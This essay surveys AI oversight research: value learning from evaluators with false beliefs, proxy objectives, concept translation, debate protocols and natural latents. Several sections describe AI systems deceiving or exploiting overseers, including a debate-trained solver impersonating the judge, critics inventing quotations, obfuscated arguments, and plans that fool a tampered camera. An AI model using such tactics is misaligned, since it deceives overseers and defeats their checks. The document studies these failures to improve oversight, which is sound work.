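Vulnerabilities in code, which Lang and Forré also use as an example, show how this works. The numbers here are invented. A reviewer cares about three features of a program: whether it works, whether the code is messy, and whether it has a security vulnerability. The weights are R = (10, −1, −8). The reviewer thinks that clean code is never vulnerable and that messy code is vulnerable half the time. There are four possible observations, and the middle three columns of the table are the matrix E:

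| Observation | Works | Messy | Vulnerable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests pass, code looks clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2. Tests pass, code looks messy | 1 | 1 | ½ | 5 |
| 3. Tests fail, code looks clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tests fail, code looks messy | 0 | 1 | ½ | −5 |

The weights (10, −5, 0) give the same four scores, so the learner can't tell a reviewer concerned about vulnerabilities from one concerned only about messy code. The difference matters for real programs. The matrix Λ has eight rows, one for each combination of the three features. With the true weights, a working program that is clean but vulnerable is worth 2, and one that is messy but secure is worth 9. With (10, −5, 0), they are worth 10 and 5, so an AI using those weights would choose the vulnerable program.

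Lang and Forré call this ambiguity. Two lists of weights fit the same scores if their difference N satisfies EN = 0, and the resulting values differ by ΛN. In the example, N can be any multiple of (0, 1, −2), because the reviewer's belief about vulnerability is always half the belief about messiness. The same problem arises for the strangers in *The Pointers Problem*. If a feature has the same strength in every observation that the evaluator scores, its weight cannot be inferred from comparisons between those observations.

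A belief model is complete when no ambiguity remains, that is, when EN = 0 always implies ΛN = 0. Equivalently, every row of Λ is a sum of multiples of rows of E, so the learner can calculate the value of any course of events from the scores of observations. Completeness doesn't require the learner to know every weight, because a feature's weight makes no difference if no possible program has that feature.

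Now add a fifth observation. The tests pass and the code looks clean, but a security scanner reports a vulnerability, and the reviewer believes it. The new row of E is (1, 0, 1), and its score is 2. The alternative weights would give 10, which rules them out. The learner can now solve for all three weights:

- Observation 1 gives "works" a weight of 10.
- The fifth observation scores 8 less than observation 1, so "vulnerable" has a weight of −8.
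- Observation 2 scores 5, and 10 − 8/2 = 6, so "messy" has a weight of −1.

The model is complete even though the reviewer is still wrong about clean code. The reviewer's false beliefs do no harm as long as the learner knows what they are. But if the learner wrongly thought the reviewer expected only a quarter of messy programs to be vulnerable, it would also get the reviewer's values wrong. It would calculate a weight of −3 for messiness, because 10 − 8/4 − 3 = 5.

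### When the AI's features are finer than the evaluator's

Nobody knows an evaluator's features and beliefs as exactly as this, so Lang and Forré introduce a looser condition, called covering. A second belief model has its own features, with matrices Λ′ and E′. It covers the evaluator's model if, for any weights R the evaluator might have, some weights R′ on the new features give the same values for all courses of events and the same scores for all observations:

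Λ′R′ = ΛR and E′R′ = ER.

If a belief model covers the evaluator's and is complete, the learner can recover the evaluator's values by finding any weights on the new features that reproduce the scores. Covering guarantees that some such weights give the right values, and completeness guarantees that all weights that reproduce the scores give the same values, so any weights the learner finds will give the right values.

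Both conditions are necessary in general. Suppose the learner in the code example uses only "works" and "messy" as features, and has only the first four observations. Only the weights 10 and −5 fit every score, so this model is complete. But it doesn't cover the reviewer's model, so it gives a clean, vulnerable program a value of 10 instead of 2.

Lang and Forré prove that covering holds if a linear map Ψ translates the new features into the evaluator's features and meets two conditions. It must turn the new description of each course of events into the evaluator's description, and it must turn the new model's account of the evaluator's beliefs into the evaluator's actual beliefs. The proof takes R′ = ΨᵀR, where Ψᵀ is the transpose that the first section called Φ, so the totals are the same in either set of features.

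Suppose an AI distinguishes two kinds of vulnerability. An overflow lets a program write past the end of the memory reserved for a piece of data, and an injection flaw lets it run a user's text as a command. If no program has both, the reviewer's "vulnerable" is the sum of the two, and

Ψ = (1, 0, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1, 1),

with semicolons between the rows. For observation 2, the AI might represent the reviewer's beliefs as (1, 1, 0.3, 0.2), which Ψ turns into (1, 1, 0.5), as required. For the fifth observation it might have (1, 0, 0.6, 0.4), which becomes (1, 0, 1). The weights ΨᵀR are (10, −1, −8, −8), and they reproduce all five scores.

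So do the weights (10, −1, 0, −20), which make overflows harmless. In each of the five observations, the beliefs about overflows and injection flaws are in the ratio 3 to 2 or both zero, so the scores can't separate them. The finer features cover the reviewer's, but the model is no longer complete. A sixth observation, in which the scanner specifically reports an overflow, would fix this. In general, adding features can't destroy covering, because the learner can give the extra ones a weight of zero. But it may create ambiguity that requires more varied feedback to resolve.

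Oversight of this kind needs only a one-way translation, the map Ψ from the AI's features to the human's. Nobody has to find that translation, because the learner fits the weights directly. This is an advantage over eliciting latent knowledge, where the overseer needs the answer itself. But someone still needs a reason to believe that a suitable Ψ exists, and a good account of the evaluator's beliefs in the AI's terms. Lang and Forré tentatively propose getting both from the internal representations of a foundation model (a large general-purpose network) adapted to mimic the evaluator's beliefs.

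Linearity is a substantial assumption. If a program could have both an overflow and an injection flaw, those two features would sum to 2, while the reviewer's feature "has a vulnerability" would still be 1. Adding a feature for "has both", with an entry of −1 in the bottom row of Ψ, would fix this case. This may be why large collections of features, such as those from sparse autoencoders, appeal to people who want covering, though such collections also make completeness harder to get.

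### What a score leaves open

States with the same human description get the same score. In the three-bit vault, an overseer who cares only that the diamond is inside gives four of the eight states the top score, and a planner that maximises the score could choose any of the four. This is fine as long as the overseer's concepts include everything they would care about. If they don't, the planner can make any change that leaves the description the same, such as turning a lump of jadeite into nephrite.

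A planner may even have a reason to make such changes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a robot whose objective leaves out some of what a person wants. They represent the state of the world as a list of L attributes, and the person's utility U increases with each of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and lowering any attribute frees resources for others. The robot's objective, or proxy, increases with J of the attributes (J < L) and does not depend on the rest.

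If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores will be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an ignored attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy. Competition for resources is enough to cause this, even if the robot isn't hostile to the person's other interests.

Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The system optimises a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 and the others at 7, so utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The system keeps shifting resources until revenue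 and engagement quality are both about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the conditions for much larger losses. For every utility level u, the possible states with at least that utility must form a bounded set, which roughly means that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. At least one ignored attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Optimising the proxy then eventually brings utility down to u or lower, however low u is. The recommender doesn't lose this much because, with a sum of squares, pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

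Two cases with only revenue a and well-being w show how much depends on the shape of the utility function. In both, a + w can be at most 0, and the robot maximises a.

- If U = 2a + w, each unit of revenue is always worth more than the unit of well-being it costs. Utility rises forever, and leaving out well-being does no harm.
- If U = −e^(−a) − e^(−w), each attribute matters more as it gets scarcer. Starting from a = −1 and w = 1, utility rises from −3.1 to −2 when both reach 0. By a = 5 and w = −5 it has fallen to −148, and there is no limit to how far it can fall.

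People probably value most important things in the second way, at least over some range. Still, the theorem describes what happens if optimisation continues indefinitely. It doesn't give a time by which the losses begin, and it assumes that the proxy never changes.

Listing every attribute would not be enough if the objective weighed one of them wrongly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can collect a large reward M at its real goal but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state with little reward. If the objective also gives M/20 per step for staying in a state that is useful only for reaching the goal, the agent stays there. With 100 steps in the ordinary state after each visit to the goal, for instance, pursuing the goal would average only about M/100 per step.

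Errors in the reading map cause a related problem, because a search for high scores also finds states that the map misreads. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 keeps the diamond safe, and the map wrongly classifies 1 in 100 of the others as safe. Of 100,000 random plans, 100 keep the diamond safe and 999 only appear to. A search that picks any plan classified as safe will pick an unsafe one 91% of the time, even though the map is right for 99% of plans.

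### Cautious optimisation and changing objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* suggests, as one remedy, that the robot keep every ignored attribute at its starting value. If the proxy agrees with the person's utility at those values, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in the person's utility. This resembles the put function of a lens, which changes what a view shows and leaves the rest of the source alone. But it is hard to know what to keep fixed, because the person hasn't listed the ignored attributes. The robot could instead try to change as little as possible overall, measured in its own variables, but every useful plan changes something, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

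The other remedy is to update the proxy as the world changes. If the robot can waste resources, frequent updates guarantee nothing, because it might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny amount of revenue before the person reacts. The safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the assumption that the robot lowers ignored attributes only when this frees resources it uses for the proxy.

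Under that assumption, the person should put into the proxy the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the recommender, this quantity is 1/(2s) for an attribute with value s. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose a good proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, it is 0.1 for each, and the designers should stop or choose again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small enough steps of this kind always increase utility. If the robot also holds the ignored attributes fixed, and the person keeps pairing the attribute that adds the most with the one that adds the least, the process reaches the best possible state.

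These guarantees depend on the person seeing the state at every step, including the attributes missing from the current proxy. A designer whose report leaves out well-being won't notice that it has fallen, so won't know to add it back to the objective. Updating therefore makes it possible to shorten the objective, but not the report. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and must not interfere with the updates.

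### Three claims about oversight

People who say that a translation makes oversight possible may be making any of three claims:

- This listed harm is absent.
- Nothing the overseer would care about is absent from the report.
- The overseer can instruct the model in the model's own terms.

To establish that a listed harm such as camera tampering is absent, the overseer needs only a reading map for tampering. The map may raise false alarms or return "unknown", as long as it never returns "no tampering" when the state represents tampering. It has to meet this standard for the plans a search would select, which may be very different from the ones people have checked.

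The claim about the whole report is much stronger. Let V be anything the overseer would care about if they understood the state s. The report r(s) covers V only if states with the same report always have the same V.

In the three-bit vault there are 256 possible yes-or-no concerns. A report that gives only the diamond bit covers 4 of them: "the diamond is inside", "it is not inside", and the two that have the same answer in every state. Adding the camera bit raises this to 16, and only a report with all three bits, including the wiring bit, covers all 256.

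A two-way translation always meets the condition, because no two states share a description. A one-way translation can also meet it if everything it leaves out is unimportant, but the overseer would have to know that the missing distinctions are unimportant, and they may have no words for them. One can test for losslessness without a list of concerns, by checking round trips that start from the model's state. But losslessness doesn't guarantee understanding. A printout of all the activations loses nothing, yet no overseer could use it to find out whether the diamond is safe.

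A reading map r is enough to instruct a model if the instruction can leave details open. "Keep the diamond inside" picks out the set of states that r reads as "inside", and any of those states counts as success, provided that there is at least one. The model chooses the remaining details. To specify one particular state, the overseer needs a writing map w, which should satisfy r(w(y)) = y so that the state w(y) matches the instruction y.

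An overseer can specify any state the model can represent, including the pattern in the wiring, only if every state s equals w(y) for some instruction y. Combined with the previous condition, this makes the translation two-way, because w(r(s)) = w(r(w(y))) = w(y) = s. Overseers will seldom need that much control. If the model can carry out the instruction "change this and leave everything else as it is", they can protect details they have no words for.

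Even simple instructions fail if human concepts have no usable definition in the model's terms. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, an essay about disagreements with the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers an extreme case in which a faithful translation of those concepts is too long to fit in the system. It concludes that full alignment with human values would then be impossible. An instruction to keep the diamond inside would also fail, because the system would have no room for what "diamond" and "inside" mean to the person giving it.

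A correct translation of an instruction doesn't make the model act on it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* distinguishes a system that merely tracks "quoted human concepts" from one whose goals are connected to them. A model could represent exactly which states people would call safe, but use that information only to predict what they will say.

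## Which direction does debate need?

Debate needs only a one-way translation, from the debaters' concepts to the judge's, and only for the claims that the judge ends up checking. An overseer who scores a plan has to understand everything about it that matters, while a debate judge may have to understand only one sentence. But that sentence may depend on a concept the judge doesn't have.

### The debate game

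In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI models to play a zero-sum game. Both models see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. After training, developers can use the models' answers without running debates. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues regard whether it is as an empirical question.

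One of their examples is counting primes. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 169. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 169. The true numbers are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to it. They repeat this with the half he chose, and after about ten rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. For primes up to a trillion, this takes about 40 rounds, while counting them directly would mean testing a trillion numbers.

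Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. With perfect play and polynomially many turns, debate can then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy because real models don't play perfectly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the transcript the judge must inspect, and finds that very few are enough even for complex tasks.

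It doesn't matter if Alice counted the primes by a method that nobody else understands, because the judge only needs to understand the question, the answers and the claims along the one path the debate takes. The debaters have to know whether each of these claims is true, so they need a reading map from what they represent to human claims. Debate doesn't need a writing map. Nobody has to build or inspect the reading map, because the game rewards each debater for exposing the other's mistranslations.

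The judge still needs something to check. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the three-bit vault, a judge who sees only the camera bit can't settle a dispute about the diamond bit. Debate helps if the tampering leaves a trace the judge can check, such as a gap in the camera's log.

Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, which would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Bob might see that Alice represents the diamond as gone when she says it is safe. But the judge can't read her activations, so Bob still needs an argument in human terms.

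### Arguments that use a concept the judge lacks

Suppose the debate is about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that a particular lemma is the first mistake, and the debate narrows to one inference:

1. Any free functor from sets to groups is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
2. There is only one such forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
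4. So there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

Irving and colleagues think a judge who knows basic mathematics but no category theory can still see that Alice is wrong if both debaters accept the first three lines and Alice rejects the fourth. The judge treats "left adjoint" as an unexplained word and checks only the form of the argument. Alice can't then dispute line 3, because she has already committed to line 4 as the first mistake.

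This no longer works if the debaters disagree about a premise that contains the unknown word. Someone could try to teach the judge the concept, or the debaters could restate the argument without it. Irving and colleagues worry about concepts that people can't formalise, since the judge can't check those mechanically. Three results from logic help to show when a restatement exists and how long it might be, but they are about formal proofs, so applying them to debate is an extrapolation.

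The first is about conservative extensions. A theory in the judge's vocabulary can be extended by adding a new concept and some axioms about it. The extension is conservative if the old theory could already prove every sentence in the old vocabulary that the extension proves. Unlike an interpretation of one theory in another, an extension keeps the old words and their meanings. If the debater's theory is a conservative extension of the judge's, every conclusion it proves in the judge's words also has a proof entirely in those words.

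An explicit definition is always conservative, because one can replace the new word with its definition, but doing so can make an argument much longer. Suppose the judge knows only what it means for one cell to be the daughter of another. Call a daughter of a daughter a level-1 descendant, a level-1 descendant of a level-1 descendant a level-2 descendant, and so on. Thirty such definitions fit on a page, but a level-30 descendant is 2³⁰ divisions away, so claiming that one cell is a level-30 descendant of another takes more than a billion steps to write out in terms of daughters.

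Debate handles this kind of growth well, but only if Bob knows which half of the line of descent is wrong in each round. Alice names a cell halfway along the line, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this with that half. After 30 rounds, the judge has to check only one division.

Removing other concepts lengthens proofs much more. ACA₀, the theory that adds sets of numbers to Peano arithmetic (PA), is a conservative extension of PA. But logicians have found a series of sentences about numbers that all have short proofs in ACA₀ and very long ones in PA. They proved that the shortest PA proofs grow like a tower of exponents, 2^(2^(2^…)), that gets taller along the series.

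Debate can't make up for a speed-up of this size. If each round splits a claim into two, d rounds can cover an argument with at most 2^d final steps, so an argument with N final steps needs at least log₂ N rounds. If N is a tower of five 2s, which has 19,729 digits, the debate needs at least 65,536 rounds. With one more 2 in the tower, the minimum number of rounds has 19,729 digits.

Craig's interpolation theorem applies to a single inference. If A entails B in first-order logic, some sentence C follows from A, entails B, and uses only non-logical words that A and B share. Let A be "the wiring is in state K, and whenever the wiring is in state K, this camera shows a recording". Let B be "if no camera that shows a recording can reveal a theft, this camera can't reveal a theft". Then C can be "this camera shows a recording". So everything K contributes to the conclusion can be stated in words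 the judge knows.

The judge still needs a reason to believe C. If someone can check C by waving a hand in front of the camera, nobody needs K. Otherwise, the only support for C comes from premises that the judge can't assess. Even the shortest C can also be very long, and no computable function of the lengths of A and B bounds its length.

Some concepts can't be eliminated. Suppose we add a predicate for "true sentence of arithmetic" to Peano arithmetic (PA), with the usual rules for "and", "not" and "every". If proofs by induction can't use the predicate, the new theory is conservative, meaning that it proves no sentence of arithmetic that PA can't. If they can use it, the new theory proves that PA is consistent, which is a claim about numbers that PA can't prove. A judge who accepts PA but not the new principles has no proof of that claim.

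In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano make a similar point informally about human experts. Experts' more sophisticated concepts can make their arguments much shorter than any version a layperson could check. Experts may also trust those concepts from experience and intuition, without any argument from simpler principles. In logical terms, a concept trusted this way adds new assumptions, and restating the argument won't justify them.

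### Obfuscated arguments

Even if every claim is in plain language, the honest debater may not be able to find the false one. Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges, many about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

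Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has published. A fast test shows that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims it has none, and offers two sub-claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. The number determines the answer, but no known method can compute that answer in a reasonable time. So a claim can be in terms humans understand, and the debaters' state can determine whether it is true, even when neither debater can work it out.

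Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, because factoring is so much harder than checking the proof behind the test. Their physics examples were harder to tell apart from honest arguments. They describe a recipe for making them:

1. Pick a sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
2. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would support your answer if it were true.
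3. Argue for the sub-claim, and repeat.

If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. In that case, the debater has almost certainly assumed something false but doesn't know which assumption it is.

Honest arguments can look much the same. Two of the honest physics arguments already had around 30 steps with less than half the tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of the final claims. An honest argument with 100 independent steps, each 99% certain, has only a 37% chance of containing no mistake. A judge who checks one step will probably find nothing wrong in either kind of argument.

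Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a flaw by searching, or robust enough that a few flaws would not break it. The original theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so this difficulty did not arise. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters could use their clever representations to find the right path through an enormous argument, but those representations don't help if the argument is organised around different concepts.

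One response is to make the debaters write out everything in a form people can judge, so that nobody has to search for a path. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that this version may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the version an AI can judge is quite short.

### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Each round goes like this:

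1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for which of them are true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. Alice earns a reward proportional to the size of Bob's errors, but only if she gets their direction right.

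Suppose Alice's conclusion requires all of 100 sub-claims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither player knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true, which still implies that her conclusion is false. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is wrong by only one percentage point and she gains very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't, on average, distinguish from the truth, and that finding them takes computation comparable to hers if each claim has only a few sub-claims.

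But Bob can use the same probabilities against an honest argument with 100 true sub-claims. To guarantee that honest Alice wins, the theorem assumes that she can answer every sub-claim and that her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug is stable with ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority. If a conclusion depends on 100 sub-claims all being true, ρ is 100.

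An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each sub-claim, as above.

Stability matters more for the protocol's usefulness than for its safety. Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice if her argument is unstable, but an honest Alice will lose if every argument she can find is unstable. Arguments that spell out a missing concept step by step are likely to be unstable, since each step usually depends on all the others being right.

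The theorem's bounds show how serious this is for ordinary proofs. With d levels of splitting, honest Alice's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Splitting a proof of about a million steps in half at each level gives ρ = 2 and d = 20, so her guaranteed expected reward is only about 1/2,000,000. Bob's errors have to be smaller than that, and the bound on his computation grows with the square of the precision he needs, which multiplies it by about 4 trillion. Checking all million steps would take less computation. The theorem guarantees a reduction in computation for arguments that combine a lot of partly independent evidence, but not for long chains of deduction.

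### Experiments with weaker judges

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, a neural network, could see only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. This experiment, like much of the work that followed, tested debate with a judge who had less information than the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that by 2024 debate had helped judges who couldn't see a passage that the debaters could quote, but had helped little or not at all when nothing was hidden.

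In their own experiment, the judge saw everything. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this form of debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and had no significant effect for the other two.

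Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judges checked less once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. If it is right, debate may not help a judge who lacks a concept, because that judge may be unable to check the critic's claim and have to take the critic's word for it.

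In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate, in a setup closer to the original proposal. The model was similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Flash Lite. One copy of the model solved competition-style mathematics problems and another criticised its solutions. The judge's verdict, not the correct answer, determined the reward.

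Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge or the critic. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak without a critic and the result of training on correct answers.

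The critics weren't especially honest. They learned to quibble about the wording of problems, and they invented quotations when the judge was weakened. Without a word limit, they won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) draws on 507 decisions by human judges and many by AI judges. The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

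On questions with two options, human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but didn't improve after consultancy. An accuracy of 57.6% is still far too low for reliable oversight. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting raised accuracy to 65.3%. Among AI judges that weren't assigned a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

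None of these three experiments tests a gap in concepts between debaters and judge. Elasky and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues test a gap in ability, on tasks where debaters and judge share a vocabulary. Carro and colleagues come closer, because some judges may never have heard of mirror life. But the debaters could explain it in ordinary words, and the experiment measured prior beliefs about the topic, not whether a judge had the concepts needed to follow the argument.

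In one part of their study, Carro and colleagues had judges read a debate and then answer a different question about the same topic. A judge who had picked up the underlying idea should do better on the new question too. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but their statistical test gives p = 1.0, so the result is no evidence of transfer. The older physics debates of Barnes and Christiano are probably still the most relevant evidence, because experts there had to spell out arguments that they could have made briefly using their own concepts.

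### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, people can already verify conclusions without understanding all the concepts used to reach them. A proof assistant, such as the program Lean, checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from its rules and axioms. An AI can introduce any number of new definitions in the proof. A person who trusts the program and its axioms has to read only the theorem and the definitions that the theorem itself uses to know what has been proved.

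So only the statement needs translating. Obfuscation doesn't help a dishonest prover either. The program checks every step and rejects the proof if even one step among a million is false, so nobody has to know in advance where the mistake is.

The vault doesn't have this advantage. "The diamond is inside" has no agreed formal definition, and a proof of it would need premises about cameras, robbers and wiring. Lean can check that the conclusion follows from those premises, but not that the premises are true. If a premise uses a concept the overseer lacks, the overseer is in the same position as the debate judge.

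Many mathematicians don't think verification is enough even in mathematics. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration, which one of them posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object to companies using such problems as benchmarks. They see solving a problem as a means to understanding. *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises their argument that famous problems were useful landmarks because whoever solved one had usually found a new method. A proof that nobody understands can be correct without giving mathematicians a method they can use.

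Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that the classification of finite simple groups already takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. It may take a whole community to interpret what an AI produces, but he doesn't think that is necessarily a defect.

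Nguyen is right that verification has never required one person to grasp everything. But Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, raises a problem that matters more for oversight, which is that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply tell mathematicians which answers they want. Given a machine-checked proof that the lump of jade was still in the vault, the overseers of 1763 still would not have known to ask about jadeite.

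## When is a translation between two minds' concepts guaranteed to exist?

Eliciting latent knowledge, oversight through human judgement, and debate all need a reading map from a model's concepts to human ones, but none gives a reason to expect that one exists. Several theorems do, for two agents or networks that make the same predictions. They give conditions under which the hidden variables of one are a function of the hidden variables of the other.

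Wentworth and Lorell call the agents Alice and Bob. Both assign the same probabilities to a pair of observables, X₁ and X₂. In the vault, X₁ could be the camera footage and X₂ the reading of a scale under the pedestal. Each agent explains the observables with their own latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure, without knowing Bob's latent, that hers is a function of it. If Alice is a human overseer and Bob is a model, that function is a reading map.

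### Natural latents

The answer depends on two properties that a latent can have:

- It mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value. Whatever one observable reveals about the other then goes through the latent. The bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls.
- It is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if each of them alone determines it. If the observables are two small patches of a photograph of a bike, either patch gives away the bike's colour.

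A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. Anyone can estimate it from either chunk (redundancy), and someone who already knows it learns almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from those in the other (mediation).

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For a latent R with separate possible values, the argument is short:

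1. Fix a value of M. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. Let p be the probability, given that value of M, that R equals some particular r. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) each equal r with probability p, and by independence they both equal r with probability p².
3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, so they both equal r with probability p.
4. Therefore p² = p, and p is either 0 or 1. Given M, only one value of R is possible, so R is a function of M.

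The theorem also has an approximate form. If X₁ and X₂ share at most ε₁ bits of information given M, and either one alone leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about R, then H(R|M) is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂.

### A thousand coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

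The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε₁ = 0. Let R be the median of the first batch. The first batch determines R, and the second nearly does, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. This number is small because a batch of 1,000 flips reveals the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt about R only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The chance of that is 6%, and the doubt is then about one bit, which makes roughly 0.06 bits overall.

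The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound, because the error for the first batch is zero. The actual value, calculated directly, is about 0.041 bits, so both bounds hold but are loose.

The median, on the other hand, gives little information about the bias. It also fails as a mediator. If one batch has 900 heads, another is likely to have about 900 too. In total, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only 0.9 of them.

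### What Alice can guarantee

The Guaranteed Translatability theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂ and that both of their latents are mediators. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" part follows directly because Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. The converse holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ is a mediator because, once it is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. For the guarantee to cover this choice, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, and is therefore redundant.

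Suppose the footage shows whether the diamond is inside (d) and a flicker from the wiring (k), while the scale shows only d. For now, nobody tampers with either. Alice's latent, d, is natural. Bob might use the pair (d, k), which is also a mediator. Her latent is a function of his, but his is not a function of hers, because d doesn't determine k. Bob's latent isn't natural, because the scale doesn't reveal k.

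If Bob's latent is natural too, the theorem applies in both directions and each latent is a function of the other. For example, Bob's might be "the pedestal is empty", which is Alice's with the values swapped. So a one-way translation is certain only if the human concept is natural, and the theorem guarantees a two-way translation only if the model's concept is natural too. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect models to have natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that can use only limited information to make its predictions should tend to use it, though a large network may have enough capacity to include k as well.

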